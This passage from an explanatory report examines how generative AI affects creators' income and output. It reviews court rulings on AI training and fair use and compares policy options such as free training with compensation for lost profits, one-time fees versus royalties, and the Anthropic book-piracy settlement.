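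AI output can replace a sale without copying any particular work. Leakage, the share of a work's value that users can get from an AI system without buying the work, may be nearly total for someone who needs any decent picture of a lighthouse. It is close to zero for someone who wants to read Harry Potter. Researchers have extracted whole books from language models, but Peukert notes that reconstructing the first Harry Potter novel this way would take at least 17 minutes, about $30 and considerable skill, while a used copy costs less than $2.

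Most of the evidence on creators' output concerns pictures. Peukert describes the Unsplash, DeviantArt, Lofter and marketplace studies as research on stock-photo platforms, although DeviantArt and Lofter are art communities where people also go to build a reputation. Pictures are convenient to study because artists post them often and each upload has a date. A novel can take years, so a writer who gave up in 2023 might not affect the number of books published until 2026. For writing, the best evidence so far concerns demand for writers' work. Studies that Peukert reviews found that demand and earnings have fallen for freelance translation, writing and graphic design, while demand for AI-related programming has grown.

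### When AI answers divert readers

A reader who wants one fact from an article may need only a summary. Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear on the search results page, often above the links to the websites they draw on. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested their effect with a randomised experiment. In January and February 2026, 1,065 people in the United States installed a browser extension that recorded their searches for up to two weeks. One group used Google as usual. For a second group, the extension removed the AI Overviews and moved the other results up.

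About 42 percent of searches triggered an overview. In those searches, people who saw the overview clicked on 0.38 ordinary results per search, and people for whom the extension hid it clicked on 0.61. The overviews reduced clicks by 38 percent and made searches without any click 33 percent more common. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen give slightly larger effects of 39.8 and 34.5 percent. When a search did not trigger an overview, the two groups clicked equally often, as one would expect if the overviews caused the difference.

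The overviews did not lead people to search more, so publishers did not recover the lost visits that way. Links inside the overviews supplied only about 8 percent of all clicks. Clicks on sponsored links, which Google sells, did not change. In a survey at the end, people who had gone without overviews were as satisfied with their searches as the others, though such a coarse measure could miss a few seconds saved on each search.

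Random assignment makes this experiment more convincing than a simple comparison of searches. One such comparison, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), found that people clicked on a result in 8 percent of visits to pages with an overview and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in only 1 percent of visits. But Google may show overviews mainly for simple questions that would have led to fewer clicks anyway.

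How much lost clicks reduce creation depends on how much each visit earns and on what publishers do when they earn less. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* gives the example of Business Insider, which lost 55 percent of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025 and cut 21 percent of its staff. AI can explain only part of that loss, since the period began months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and about two years before Google released AI Overviews to the US public.

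Some evidence suggests that AI products have not reduced visits to news websites. Peukert reports that Duch-Brown and colleagues (2025) compared traffic to news websites in the United States, where Google had introduced AI Overviews, with traffic in the European Union, where it had not yet. Overall traffic remained stable. When ChatGPT began including links in its answers, visits to news sites increased, although people looked at fewer pages per visit.

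Both findings can be true because many people go straight to a newspaper's website, so total traffic can hold steady while search traffic falls. A search for the latest news may also be less likely to end with a summary than a search for a fact, and particular publishers can lose traffic even if the average doesn't fall. Peukert compares AI answers to Google News, which helped publishers find readers. When Google News closed in Spain, visits to news sites fell by 8 to 14 percent. However, Google News showed headlines and short extracts, while an AI Overview may answer the whole question. For ordinary search results, Agarwal and Sen's experiment is stronger evidence than this comparison.

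Diverting readers to AI can directly reduce creation when those readers are also contributors. On Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions for free, activity fell markedly after the release of ChatGPT, according to several studies that Peukert cites. A programmer who asks a chatbot doesn't post the question, so nobody writes a public answer. Some of the missing questions probably had answers on the site already, so little is lost when they aren't posted. But questions about new software would have produced new knowledge, and paying people to answer them would not help much if nobody posted them.

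### Cheaper tools and unpaid motives

AI also reduces the first-copy cost of many works, which should lead people to create more. About 11 percent of the artists in Lin's sample used AI, and the established artists among them posted 55 to 60 percent more than before. Peukert cites an experiment in which AI cut the time professionals needed for writing tasks by about 40 percent and improved quality by nearly 20 percent.

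If AI similarly cut the cost of the book in the earlier example by 40 percent, from $40,000 to $24,000, the author could lose $26,000 of the $50,000 in revenue and still break even. Falling revenue therefore does not always mean fewer works. But authors would save little or nothing if they don't want to use AI, or if their main cost is work that AI can't do, such as months of interviews.

The variety of works can also fall even as their number grows. In studies that Peukert reviews, AI helped some creators produce more novel work, but the average work became less novel. On Unsplash, the photographers who left changed the mix of pictures, and the researchers estimated that releasing the dataset reduced the variety of new images by about 4 percent over three years.

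Peukert cites research showing that people create for self-expression, status and taking part in a community, as well as for money. The Unsplash photographers were already giving their work away, so lost income from the site does not easily explain their reaction. They may have cared about recognition or unexpected commercial use. A small payment might not satisfy someone who wants credit or the right to refuse. Researchers studying volunteer work and blood donation have found that payment can make people less willing to help.

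Still, payment matters to many artists. Peukert also cites evidence that artists spend more time on their art when they expect it to earn more. The opera study supports this, at least for people who made a living from their work.

### Do developers still need new human work?

If people created less, readers and viewers would be worse off even if AI systems never needed new human work. If AI systems do need it, developers and their customers would also be worse off, and developers would have their own reason to pay for it.

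Peukert reports that, in a comparison by Jia and Nagaraj (2025), language models gave systematically better answers about copyrighted books in their training data than about copyrighted books that were not. This suggests that reviews and summaries elsewhere on the web do not fully substitute for the book. But the comparison does not show how much one book adds to a model's general ability, such as its skill in medicine or law. It also covers only existing books. New books would improve answers in the same way mainly when people ask about those books.

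More training data of the same kind improves a model by less and less, but data can also lose value with age. Peukert describes a large experiment on a news website that recommended articles based on each reader's past clicks. Without fresh data, the personalised recommendations lost their entire advantage after 1.5 days. However, the data consisted of clicks rather than articles, and a website collects clicks as a by-product, without paying an author. Creative works age at very different speeds. A report on yesterday's election is soon out of date, while a good explanation of calculus can stay useful for decades. The need for new work is probably greatest in news and other subjects where the facts keep changing.

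Developers might also run out of old text. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reports estimates by the research group Epoch AI of when training will have used all public human-written text. Developers often train a smaller model on more text than would minimise training costs, because a small model is cheaper to run. In one of Epoch's simplified scenarios, using five times as much text in this way could exhaust the supply by 2027. New writing cannot fill the gap, because it grows much more slowly than training datasets have. Paying authors to write more would therefore do little to relieve a general shortage of text, though new works are valuable for their particular content.

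Synthetic data, which is training material that AI systems generate, can supply almost unlimited text. Its best-known danger is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually get worse. Rare material tends to disappear first. Suppose one in every 1,000 human works is in an unusual style, and a model generates works in that style at the same rate. If a developer trains the next model only on 1,000 of its works, there is about a 37 percent chance that none of them is in the unusual style. The next model then has no examples of the style to learn from, so training later models on its output can't restore it.

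The danger is much smaller for a developer who keeps the original human works and adds synthetic ones, because the rare examples stay in the collection. Quality control also helps. Cooper, Martens and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright* that synthetic data cannot produce genuine novelty. That claim is too strong for mathematics and programming, where developers can use software to check proofs or run programs and keep only the correct results. It is more convincing for events in the world. A model can generate many plausible reports of a council meeting, but somebody or something still has to observe what the council decided.

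Developers cannot always tell which new works were made by people. Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, notes that tools for detecting AI content often fail on output from unfamiliar models, and that taking a screenshot can remove some of the labels that AI companies attach. In Chaimanowong's theoretical model of a platform that can't distinguish human work from AI work, most creators switch to AI, which leads to too many works in some parts of the market and too few in some niches. Human work may also become less varied, because better models lead people to rely on them more and produce more similar work. Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, call this the "curse of precision".

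Even if people keep creating new work, it can become harder to obtain. Cooper and colleagues describe news organisations and image libraries that have put their material behind paywalls, forbidden automated copying or signed exclusive licences with large AI companies. The companies with licences still get new material, but smaller developers and academic researchers may not.

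## Should AI developers train freely and pay only for harm?

One proposal would let developers train on any work without permission but make them compensate creators who lose income as a result. It is a compromise between requiring a licence for every work and requiring no payment.

### What the law says now

Creators can demand payment for training only if training without permission is unlawful, and courts disagree about whether it is. In the United States, the main question is whether training is fair use, which copyright law allows without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the work. Tech Policy Press' *Copyright Law Wasn’t Built for the AI Era* counts 87 copyright suits against AI companies in the United States as of March 2026.

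Two judges in the same California court ruled for AI companies in June 2025, but for different reasons. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated books was not, and Anthropic later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. He said that objecting to competition from AI-generated books was like objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write would produce competing books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that comparison. He thought a flood of AI-generated books could harm authors enough to make training unlawful in many cases. Meta still won because the 13 authors who sued had offered no meaningful evidence of such harm.

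The court in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* reached the opposite conclusion. Ross, a start-up that has since closed, trained a legal search tool on material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters's Westlaw database. In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes, the ABA Journal reported. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Rules That Developer’s Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI*, the judge considered the market effect the most important factor and found that Ross threatened Westlaw's business and Thomson Reuters's opportunities to license its data.

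A federal appeals court upheld his ruling on September 29, 2026 (Authors Alliance, *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, 2026). This was the first appeals court decision on AI training and fair use, but it may not decide cases about chatbots. Ross's tool did not generate text, and the court stressed that it was not ruling on generative AI (Law360, *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*). Ross has asked the full court to rehear the case (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*).

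The trial judges also disagreed about whether a developer harms a rightsholder simply by not paying a licence fee. Bibas counted harm to the potential market for training data, while Alsup and Chhabria did not. Chhabria considered the argument for counting it circular, because a rightsholder loses a fee only if the law required the developer to pay one.

An exception in European Union law lets companies copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, if they have lawful access and the rightsholder has not opted out. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German collective management organisation for music, in its case against OpenAI over song lyrics. The court treated lyrics memorised in a model as copies, and held that the exception covers preparing the training data but not training the model (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s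 claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). It left damages for later. OpenAI's appeal was still pending in July 2026, when the same court ruled largely for GEMA against the music generator Suno. That judgment was not final either, according to the German news report *KI-Urteil* (2026).

The EU's highest court has yet to rule on AI training. Its first generative AI case is *Like Company v. Google*, in which a Hungarian publisher objects to the Gemini chatbot's use of its news articles. One of the court's advisers gave a non-binding opinion on November 3, 2026. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, treated the questions about training as hypothetical, since nothing suggested that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He answered them anyway, sometimes only provisionally, and found that copying works for training did not unreasonably prejudice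 rightsholders. He was stricter about answers based on retrieved articles, although anyone may still use the facts in them. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, explains that such answers can infringe publishers' rights if they let readers skip the article or if the system bypassed a paywall to scrape it.

In American law, harm to the market mostly helps to decide whether training is fair use, rather than how much the developer owes. If training is fair use, the developer owes authors nothing for it, even if their sales collapse. If it is not, a court can award an author who lost no sales up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement.

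### Gans's model of copyright and training

The economist Joshua Gans looked for a better rule between full copyright and no copyright. *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares those two rules to a third, free training with compensation for harm.

In his model, the government first chooses one of these rules. Each creator then decides how good to make a work, and a single AI developer decides how good to make its product. No one knows how much leakage each work suffers until the developer releases the product. The creators and the developer then set their prices, and people decide what to buy.

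Gans assumes that the developer cannot negotiate licences before training. One widely used training dataset contains hundreds of thousands of books, and neither side can easily tell how much a given book improves a model.

Leakage, which Gans writes as ρ, reduces what people will pay for a work. If leakage is 30 percent, a reader who would have paid $10 for a book will pay $7.

Let x be the quality of a work, and suppose that readers value the work at amounts spread evenly from zero to x. With leakage, the most that anyone will pay is (1 − ρ)x. The best price is half of that, as in the worked example of the $40,000 book, and half the readers buy. If the number of readers is set at 1, the creator's revenue is ½ × ½(1 − ρ)x, or ¼(1 − ρ)x. Gans assumes that quality costs ½x², so each improvement costs more than the one before. The creator's profit is therefore:

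¼(1 − ρ)x − ½x²

A small increase in quality brings in ¼(1 − ρ) and costs x per unit of quality added. The creator keeps improving the work until these are equal, at quality x = ¼(1 − ρ). Quality is 0.25 with no leakage and 0.175 with 30 percent leakage, a fall of 30 percent. Creators don't know the leakage when they choose quality, so they base the choice on the average they expect.

Under full copyright, Gans assumes that the damages are high enough to stop the developer from using any protected works. Creators then produce works of the highest quality, but those works do nothing to improve the AI product. Without copyright, the AI product is better but the works are worse. The result depends on γ (gamma), which measures how much training on human works reduces the cost of improving the AI product. If E is the expected leakage, having no copyright produces more total value than full copyright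 when:

γ > E² ÷ 2(1 − E)

This condition is easier to interpret as how much the AI product would have to improve to justify having no copyright, which is E²/8 in Gans's formulas. In the table, the net value of the works is their value to readers minus the cost of creating them.

| Expected leakage | Fall in quality of works | Fall in net value of works | Improvement in AI product needed to justify no copyright |
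|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 30% | 9% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 3.1% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 10.1% |

Net value falls less than quality does because lower-quality works cost less to make and because leakage lets people use works they would not have bought.

The numbers in the last column depend heavily on the simple formulas Gans chose, so they make a weaker case against copyright than they seem to. In those formulas, even an AI product trained on no protected works has eight times the net value of all the original works together. A small improvement in the AI product can therefore outweigh a large loss of books and pictures. The general trade-off is more reliable than the percentages, and Gans expects empirical research to clarify the quantities.

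He also uses the model to explain why people can learn from books without a licence. An economics teacher who has read many textbooks, or someone who summarises business books, is unlikely to cost the authors much. The Tech Policy Press article argues that this freedom always depended on the limits of human learning, since nobody could instantly memorise thousands of artists' works and produce variations on them. In Gans's terms, free learning by machines is harder to defend if it causes much more leakage than free learning by people.

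### Free training and a claim for lost profits

Under Gans's third rule, the developer may train on everything. Once the product is on sale, creators whose leakage reaches a set threshold can recover all their lost profit from the developer, and creators below it get nothing.

Creators have more reason to invest than they would without copyright, because they know they can recover a large loss. The developer also gets more and better training data than under either of the other rules. Gans compares full copyright to banning an activity, and this rule to taxing the activity according to the harm it causes. In his model, this rule always does better than no copyright, and it works best with the lowest threshold the developer can afford. With no threshold, creators have as much reason to invest as under full copyright, and the developer can still use every work.

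The book in the worked example cost $40,000 to write and earned $50,000 from 5,000 readers who paid $10 each. If leakage is 30 percent, the author's best price falls to $7, and the same 5,000 readers bring in $35,000. An author who expects this won't write the book unless the developer has to make up the $15,000 in lost revenue.

| Rule, with 30% leakage if the developer trains on the book | Author's income if the book is written | Does the author write it? | Net value after writing cost |
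|---|---|---|---|
| Full copyright, so no training on the book | $50,000 | Yes | $35,000 |
| No copyright claim | $35,000 | No | $0 |
| Lost profits, no threshold | $50,000 | Yes | $42,500 |
| Lost profits, $20,000 threshold | $35,000 | No | $0 |

Paying lost profits with no threshold creates the most value. With 30 percent leakage, people who don't buy the book recover $7,500 of the $25,000 deadweight loss through the AI system. The table leaves out any improvement the book makes to the AI product, which would add to this advantage.

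A $20,000 threshold gives this author no compensation, but it could still encourage an author to write if they don't know the leakage in advance. Suppose leakage of 10, 30 or 50 percent is equally likely. The author would lose $5,000, $15,000 or $25,000, and could recover only the $25,000. Average income would be about $43,300, which covers the cost of writing, compared with $35,000 if the author could never claim. Gans describes the rule as a kind of insurance, but unlike ordinary insurance with a deductible, it covers the whole loss if the loss is at least $20,000 and none of it otherwise.

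### Could creators prove their losses?

A court can observe the $35,000 that the book earned but must estimate the $50,000 it would have earned without AI. A new book has no earlier sales for comparison, and an older book's sales may have fallen for other reasons. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lost because they could not supply evidence of this kind of harm.

Researchers can measure harm more easily for a group of publishers than for a single one. Agarwal and Sen's experiment measured how much Google's AI Overviews reduced clicks on average, but not what any particular newspaper lost. A court could apply an average to every similar publisher, which would be cheaper than assessing each one separately, but some publishers would receive more than they had lost and others less.

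The size of the loss also depends on how the author responds. If the author kept the price of the $40,000 book at $10 instead of cutting it to $7, only about 2,860 people would buy it, and revenue would fall to about $28,600. The loss would be about $21,400, which is above the $20,000 threshold. Gans avoids this problem by basing damages on the leakage itself, which everyone in the model can observe. A real court would have to work out the leakage from prices and sales, and decide whether the author had set a sensible price.

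Real cases also involve more than one AI company. If five chatbots can summarise the same book, readers who lost access to one could use another, so each company could argue that its own chatbot made no difference. A developer might also cause leakage without copying the book itself. Gans notes in *How should we deal with copyright and AI?* that a model can produce a near copy of something without training on it directly. When the *New York Times* showed ChatGPT reproducing its articles almost word for word, OpenAI pointed out that models are more likely to memorise text that appears on many public websites.

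The Ross case would raise similar difficulties even though it involved only one rival. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*, Thomson Reuters argued that Ross had sold its tool as a cheaper replacement for Westlaw and could have built the tool from court opinions it already had, without copying Westlaw's content. If so, Ross might have attracted some Westlaw customers without copying the headnotes. A court calculating lost profits would have to exclude those customers.

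### Small losses and shared harm

Many creators who could prove a loss would not find it worth suing. If a lawsuit costs $50,000 and the author can't recover that expense, it makes no sense to sue over a $15,000 loss. If 10,000 authors are in that position, they lose $150 million in total, and the developer may pay none of it. In the United States, the Copyright Claims Board offers a cheaper way to resolve claims of up to $30,000, but the developer can refuse to take part. Authors can also sue as a group, but this is harder when the loss differs from book to book.

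Gans accepts that the costs of running the system and calculating damages count against his rule. A threshold saves money by excluding small claims, but it leaves creators with small losses uncompensated. The saving is the best reason to have a threshold, since in the model the lowest affordable threshold is otherwise best.

Gans suggests that the threshold could be a share of the creator's revenue, which would help people with low incomes. A poet who loses an entire income of $5,000 would get nothing with a $20,000 threshold, but would be covered by a 40 percent one. A newspaper that loses $10 million of its $50 million revenue would not be covered by the 40 percent threshold, although the lost money might pay for a hundred reporters.

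Harm caused by many works together is even harder to deal with. An image generator trained on ten million photographs would draw lighthouses about as well without any one of those photographs, so almost none of a photographer's losses come from the use of their own pictures. But without any of the photographs, the generator might not have been good enough to take work from anyone. If a court compares the photographer's income with what they would have earned had the developer left out only their pictures, it will award almost nothing. If the court instead assumes that the developer used no photographs at all, it may award a large sum, and the same reasoning would support claims from photographers whose pictures the developer never used.

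Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about whether this kind of competition should count. An economic argument for leaving it out is that customers gain when a new competitor offers them more choice, as they did on the stock-image marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied. But customers could lose later if too few people keep making the kinds of pictures that AI does badly.

Courts would also have to decide whether a missing licence fee is a lost profit. Gans counts only sales lost to leakage. If courts instead followed Bibas, rightsholders who had lost no sales could claim too, and the rule would become much more like ordinary copyright with judges setting the price.

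Gans's rule also takes away the right to refuse, which matters to creators who object to AI training for reasons other than money. The Unsplash photographers, who gave their pictures away, might have had no lost profits to claim. Gans says rightsholders could perhaps opt out of his system, but only if developers had a way to trace those rightsholders' works.

For these reasons, the lost-profits rule works best for large losses with an identifiable cause, such as a chatbot that reproduces a newspaper's articles for people who would otherwise subscribe. It works poorly for compensating many photographers or authors who have each lost a little.

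### When negotiation is possible

Gans's argument for the rule depends on his assumption that developers and creators cannot negotiate. In an earlier version of the paper, he considered small AI models, whose developers can negotiate with creators, and found that copyright was better than no copyright.

Suppose that training on the $40,000 book is worth $20,000 to a developer and would cost the author $15,000 in sales. With copyright, the two could agree on a fee of $17,000, and the author would earn $52,000 and write the book. Without copyright, the author would expect only $35,000 and not write it, so the developer would have no book to train on. But the developer gains only $5,000 more than the author loses, so they won't reach a deal if finding each other and agreeing on terms costs more than that. When a developer needs millions of works and each is worth only a few dollars to it, negotiating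 for them one by one would cost more than they are worth.

Negotiation is more realistic when a developer wants particular documents. Gans gives the example of a researcher who uploads a paper and builds an application that answers questions only from that paper. A chatbot that retrieves news articles also uses identifiable documents. This is an economic reason to treat retrieval more strictly than training, as Szpunar did.

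A publisher may still be too weak to refuse a company like Google. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, criticises Szpunar for assuming that publishers can bargain, which no competition authority has found. A strong rightsholder can cause the opposite problem by refusing to deal with a competitor. According to Stevens & Lee, Thomson Reuters argued that Ross, after being refused a licence, had obtained the Westlaw material through another company. Under Gans's rule, Ross could have used the headnotes without a licence, but it would have had to pay for the subscriptions it gained from them if Thomson Reuters's losses had reached the threshold.

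## Should creators be paid once or each time their work is used?

A developer can pay a rightsholder once and then use the work as much as the contract allows, or it can pay a royalty. The two can be worth the same on average and still differ in who bears the risk, how they affect the price of an AI product, how much checking they require and whether they encourage new work.

### Comparing $3,000 now with a yearly royalty

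Suppose a developer offers an author $3,000 for permanent use of a book, and the author asks for a yearly royalty instead, with the first payment today. Use of the book falls by a fifth each year, and the discount rate is 5 percent. Each payment is then worth 0.8 ÷ 1.05, or about 76 percent, as much today as the one before it. If the first payment is R, the whole series is worth:

R ÷ (1 − 0.8/1.05) = 4.2R

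So $3,000 now is worth the same as a royalty that starts at about $714 ($3,000 ÷ 4.2). The author would get $571 after one year, $457 after two, and about $3,570 in total. More than half of the $3,000 value comes from the first three payments.

The answer depends heavily on how fast the book goes out of date, which nobody knows when they sign the contract.

| Yearly fall in use | Value today of a royalty that starts at $714 | Starting royalty worth $3,000 today |
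|---|---|---|
| None | $15,000 | $143 |
| 10% | $5,000 | $429 |
| 20% | $3,000 | $714 |
| 50% | about $1,360 | about $1,570 |

With a one-time fee, the developer overpays if people soon stop using the book, and the author is underpaid if they use it for decades. With a royalty, the author's income depends on how much the book is used. A publisher with 100,000 titles can accept that risk because good and bad surprises tend to cancel out, but an author with one book can't spread it this way.

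Authors may also need the money sooner. If an author discounts future income at 15 percent, the $714 royalty is worth only about $2,350 to them, although it costs the developer $3,000. Both would prefer a one-time fee between those amounts. A royalty also ends if the developer goes out of business, and if that happened after two payments, the author would have received less than $1,300.

### How a royalty raises the price of further use

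Economists have studied the same choice for patents. *Fees versus royalties and the private value of a patent* (Kamien and Tauman, 1986) models an inventor who licenses an invention to competing firms. The inventor sets the terms, and the firms decide whether to buy a licence and then how much to produce. In this model, a fixed fee is better than a royalty for both the inventor and consumers.

Ino (2009), in *Impact of Licensing Schemes on the Private Value of a Patent*, explains that a higher royalty brings in more money per unit but also makes each unit more expensive to produce, so the licensed firm produces fewer. If an invention cuts the cost of a product from $10 to $6 and the royalty is $3, the firm decides how much to produce as though each unit cost $9. If it pays a fixed fee instead, it bases that decision on the true cost of $6.

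The same thing can happen with an AI product. Suppose a company uses a licensed archive in a research tool that has 10,000 potential customers. They value the tool at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $20, and serving each one costs $4.

| | Fixed fee of $14,000 | Royalty of $4 per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Best price for the company | $12 | $14 |
| Customers | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Company's profit | $18,000 | $18,000 |
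| Rightsholder's income | $14,000 | $12,000 |
| Consumer surplus | $16,000 | $9,000 |

The company earns the same either way, but the rightsholder and the customers do better with the fee.

A royalty on revenue raises the price less than a royalty on each customer that brings in the same amount. If the company pays 20 percent of its revenue, it keeps 80 cents of every dollar and needs $5 from a customer to cover the $4 cost. Its most profitable price is $12.50, and the rightsholder gets $9,375. A royalty per customer would have to be about $2.85 to raise as much, and the price would rise to about $13.43. If serving customers cost nothing, a share of revenue wouldn't change the price at all, though it would still give the company less reason to improve the tool.

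This example omits a disadvantage of fixed fees. A start-up that expects only 1,000 customers can pay $4 for each but may not be able to afford $14,000 in advance. Most patent licences include a royalty. *Patent licensing in a Cournot oligopoly* (Sen and Tauman, 2018) cites a study of corporate licences in which 39 percent used only royalties, 13 percent only fees and 46 percent both.

Sen and Tauman also showed that when there are many firms, the inventor usually earns more from a royalty, even though consumers pay higher prices. The inventor licenses every firm under a royalty, but under a fixed fee often does best by selling only a few licences, because each buyer is paying for an advantage over firms without one. This suggests a risk in large fixed fees for copyright works. A publisher might sell an archive to one AI company and keep it from the others, although they could all use it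 at no extra cost.

### Where the comparison with patents breaks down

A manufacturer pays for a patent because it would lose business to competitors that had the invention. Almost no single book gives an AI company that kind of advantage. In *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale*, Sag (2025) says that one work contributes approximately zero to a corpus of trillions of tokens. An author selling alone could therefore expect a tiny fee, even if the developer couldn't build the model without books as a group. Kamien and Tauman's argument fits a large publisher or a specialised archive better than it fits one author.

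Their model also assumes that everyone knows how much the invention is worth. Ino found that uncertainty alone doesn't make royalties better, provided that both sides have the same attitude to risk. But developers can know more than authors, because a developer can test how much a group of books improves a model, as Anthropic did, while the author sees only the offer. Beggs's *The Licensing of Patents under Asymmetric Information* (1992) explains royalties as a response to buyers knowing more about a patent's value than sellers do. A royalty makes the seller's income depend less on what the buyer is willing to admit the patent is worth and more on what actually happens.

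The inventor in Kamien and Tauman's model doesn't sell the product, but some rightsholders do. According to Ino, a patent owner who competes with its licensees can earn more from a royalty than from a one-time fee, because the royalty raises their costs and makes them weaker competitors. Thomson Reuters would have been competing with its own licensee if it had licensed Westlaw's headnotes to Ross. If Ross had paid a royalty, lawyers would have borne part of it through higher prices.

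The last difference is that a factory can count the products it makes with a patented process, but it is much less clear what an AI company should count.

### What counts as a use?

| Unit | Who can count it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A crawl, in which software visits and copies a page | The publisher and the AI company | The company may use one copy for any number of answers |
| A training run | The AI company | The charge is the same whether ten people use the model or a billion |
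| A model release | Anyone, if the company announces it | A company can release one large update or several small ones |
| A generated token | The AI company | The charge is the same whichever works influenced the token |
| A retrieved document | The AI company, and the publisher if the software fetches the page live | The model may use very little of the document |
| A subscription | The AI company | Someone still has to divide the money among the works |

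An AI company's retrieval software requests each document separately, so it can log every request. If it fetches an article from a newspaper's website, the newspaper's server also records the visit, and the two companies can compare logs. If the AI company keeps its own copy, only that company knows how often it used the article.

Developers can also list every book in the corpus and how many times the training software processed it, which is enough to support a fixed payment for inclusion. But the finished model answers questions without opening the books, so there is no use of an individual book to record. A royalty on answers would have to rely on an estimate of each book's influence.

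Without such estimates, a royalty per token is in effect a general charge on the AI company. Suppose a developer split 10 percent of its revenue equally among 480,000 books. It would need annual revenue of about $3.4 billion for each book to earn $714 a year. A medical textbook would earn the same as a forgotten thriller. If the developer also had to pay the owners of websites, photographs and articles, each book would earn less.

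Even for retrieval, the unit of payment affects which sources an AI company uses. If a newspaper charges one cent per article and a press release on the same subject is free, the company saves money by retrieving the press release. Using the newspaper article would have cost society nothing extra, so the worse answer is a form of deadweight loss.

With a fixed fee, the rightsholder has to judge what the work is worth before the deal, but afterwards only needs to check that the money arrives and that the developer respects any limits in the contract. With a royalty, the rightsholder doesn't have to predict how much the work will be used, but does have to trust or inspect the developer's records each year. If an audit costs $20,000, a large news company may think it worthwhile, but an author who expects $714 will not.

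### Ted Nelson and Jaron Lanier on paying for every reuse

People proposed payments for each small use of a text long before chatbots. Ted Nelson, a pioneer of hypertext, began planning a publishing network called Xanadu in 1960. His *A publishing and royalty model for networked documents* describes its payment scheme. A publisher sets a price per byte, roughly one character of English text. Readers order any part of a document, from a single byte to the whole work, and pay only for what they receive.

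Nelson dealt with quotation in Xanadu through what he called transclusion. An author who quotes a paragraph inserts a pointer to the original instead of copying it. When someone reads the new document, the network fetches the paragraph from its original publisher and pays that publisher automatically. The author can quote anything on the network without asking, because every publisher has already agreed to sell fragments.

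An earlier version had one standard rate for everyone. *3.793 copyright, cont. (64)*, a post on an academic discussion list, quotes Nelson's suggestion of a thousandth of a cent per byte. At that rate, a 70,000-word novel would cost about $4 and a 50-word quotation about 0.3 cents.

Nelson's system never replaced the ordinary web, and most later systems for payments of less than a dollar also failed, partly because processing a payment could cost more than the payment itself. Readers also had to keep deciding whether the next page was worth a few cents. These problems are smaller when the customer is an AI company, because its software can make the decisions and settle thousands of charges in one monthly bill.

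But Xanadu can charge only for text that the network delivers. A language model that has learned from a paragraph can explain the same idea in new words without fetching or quoting anything, so there is no pointer to follow back to the source.

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, instead wants creators to be paid according to how much their work influences what an AI produces. He argued in a 2013 book that internet companies take valuable information from people in exchange for free services, and later applied the argument to AI under the name "data dignity". If someone asked an AI for an animated film of their children among talking cats in a world of oil paint, the system would identify the painters, cat portraitists, voice actors and writers who most influenced the result, and might pay them.

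Lanier thinks the system could begin with the few people who made a special contribution to a particular output and ignore the billions whose writing taught the model ordinary grammar. That would reduce the number of payments, but identifying the special contributors would still require a reliable measure of influence, and Sag argues that current technology doesn't provide one. Nelson's proposal, by contrast, needs only a record of what the network sent.

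### What did the Anthropic settlement buy?

The $3,000 in the worked example is close to what Anthropic agreed in a settlement to pay for each eligible book it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. The settlement isn't a licence, though the payment resembles a one-off licence fee.

The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) ends claims over what Anthropic did with the listed books up to August 25, 2025, including downloading, scanning, storing and training on them. Authors can still sue over anything Anthropic does later, or over what its models produce. The agreement states that it gives Anthropic no licence to train on the books. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files unless it is legally required to keep them.

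Even the connection to training is uncertain. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) describes the payments as compensation for using pirated books to train Claude. But the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports that Anthropic said no part of either library was in the training data of any model it had released commercially.

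The $3,000 per work reflects the penalties for piracy more than the value of books to an AI company. American courts can award at least $750 per work for ordinary infringement, and the judge noted that $3,000 was four times that minimum. If a jury had awarded the maximum of $150,000 for each of the 482,460 listed books, Anthropic would have owed about $72 billion. But the judge warned that courts might have reduced an award of many billions, so a trial would have been risky for the authors too.

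The settlement pays the same amount for every book, which avoids arguments about what each one contributed. Rightsholders claimed 440,490 of the books, or 91.3 percent, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. The first payments, about 70 percent of the total, were $2,203.56 per book and were due in the week of November 23, 2026. Anthropic had to pay in the rest within 30 days of selling shares to the public, which it did in November.

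For most books other than educational ones, the default is for the author and publisher to split the sum equally, so an author would receive about $1,100 from the first payment. The judge awarded the lawyers about 6.8 percent of the fund in fees, down from the 12.5 percent they requested.

Even a uniform payment needed a lot of administration. The organisers contacted nearly 595,000 possible claimants, and a court-appointed official settles disputes over ownership. Books qualified only if someone had registered their copyright in time. Some authors lost their payment because their publisher had not done this, and Macmillan offered to compensate its authors for the mistake.

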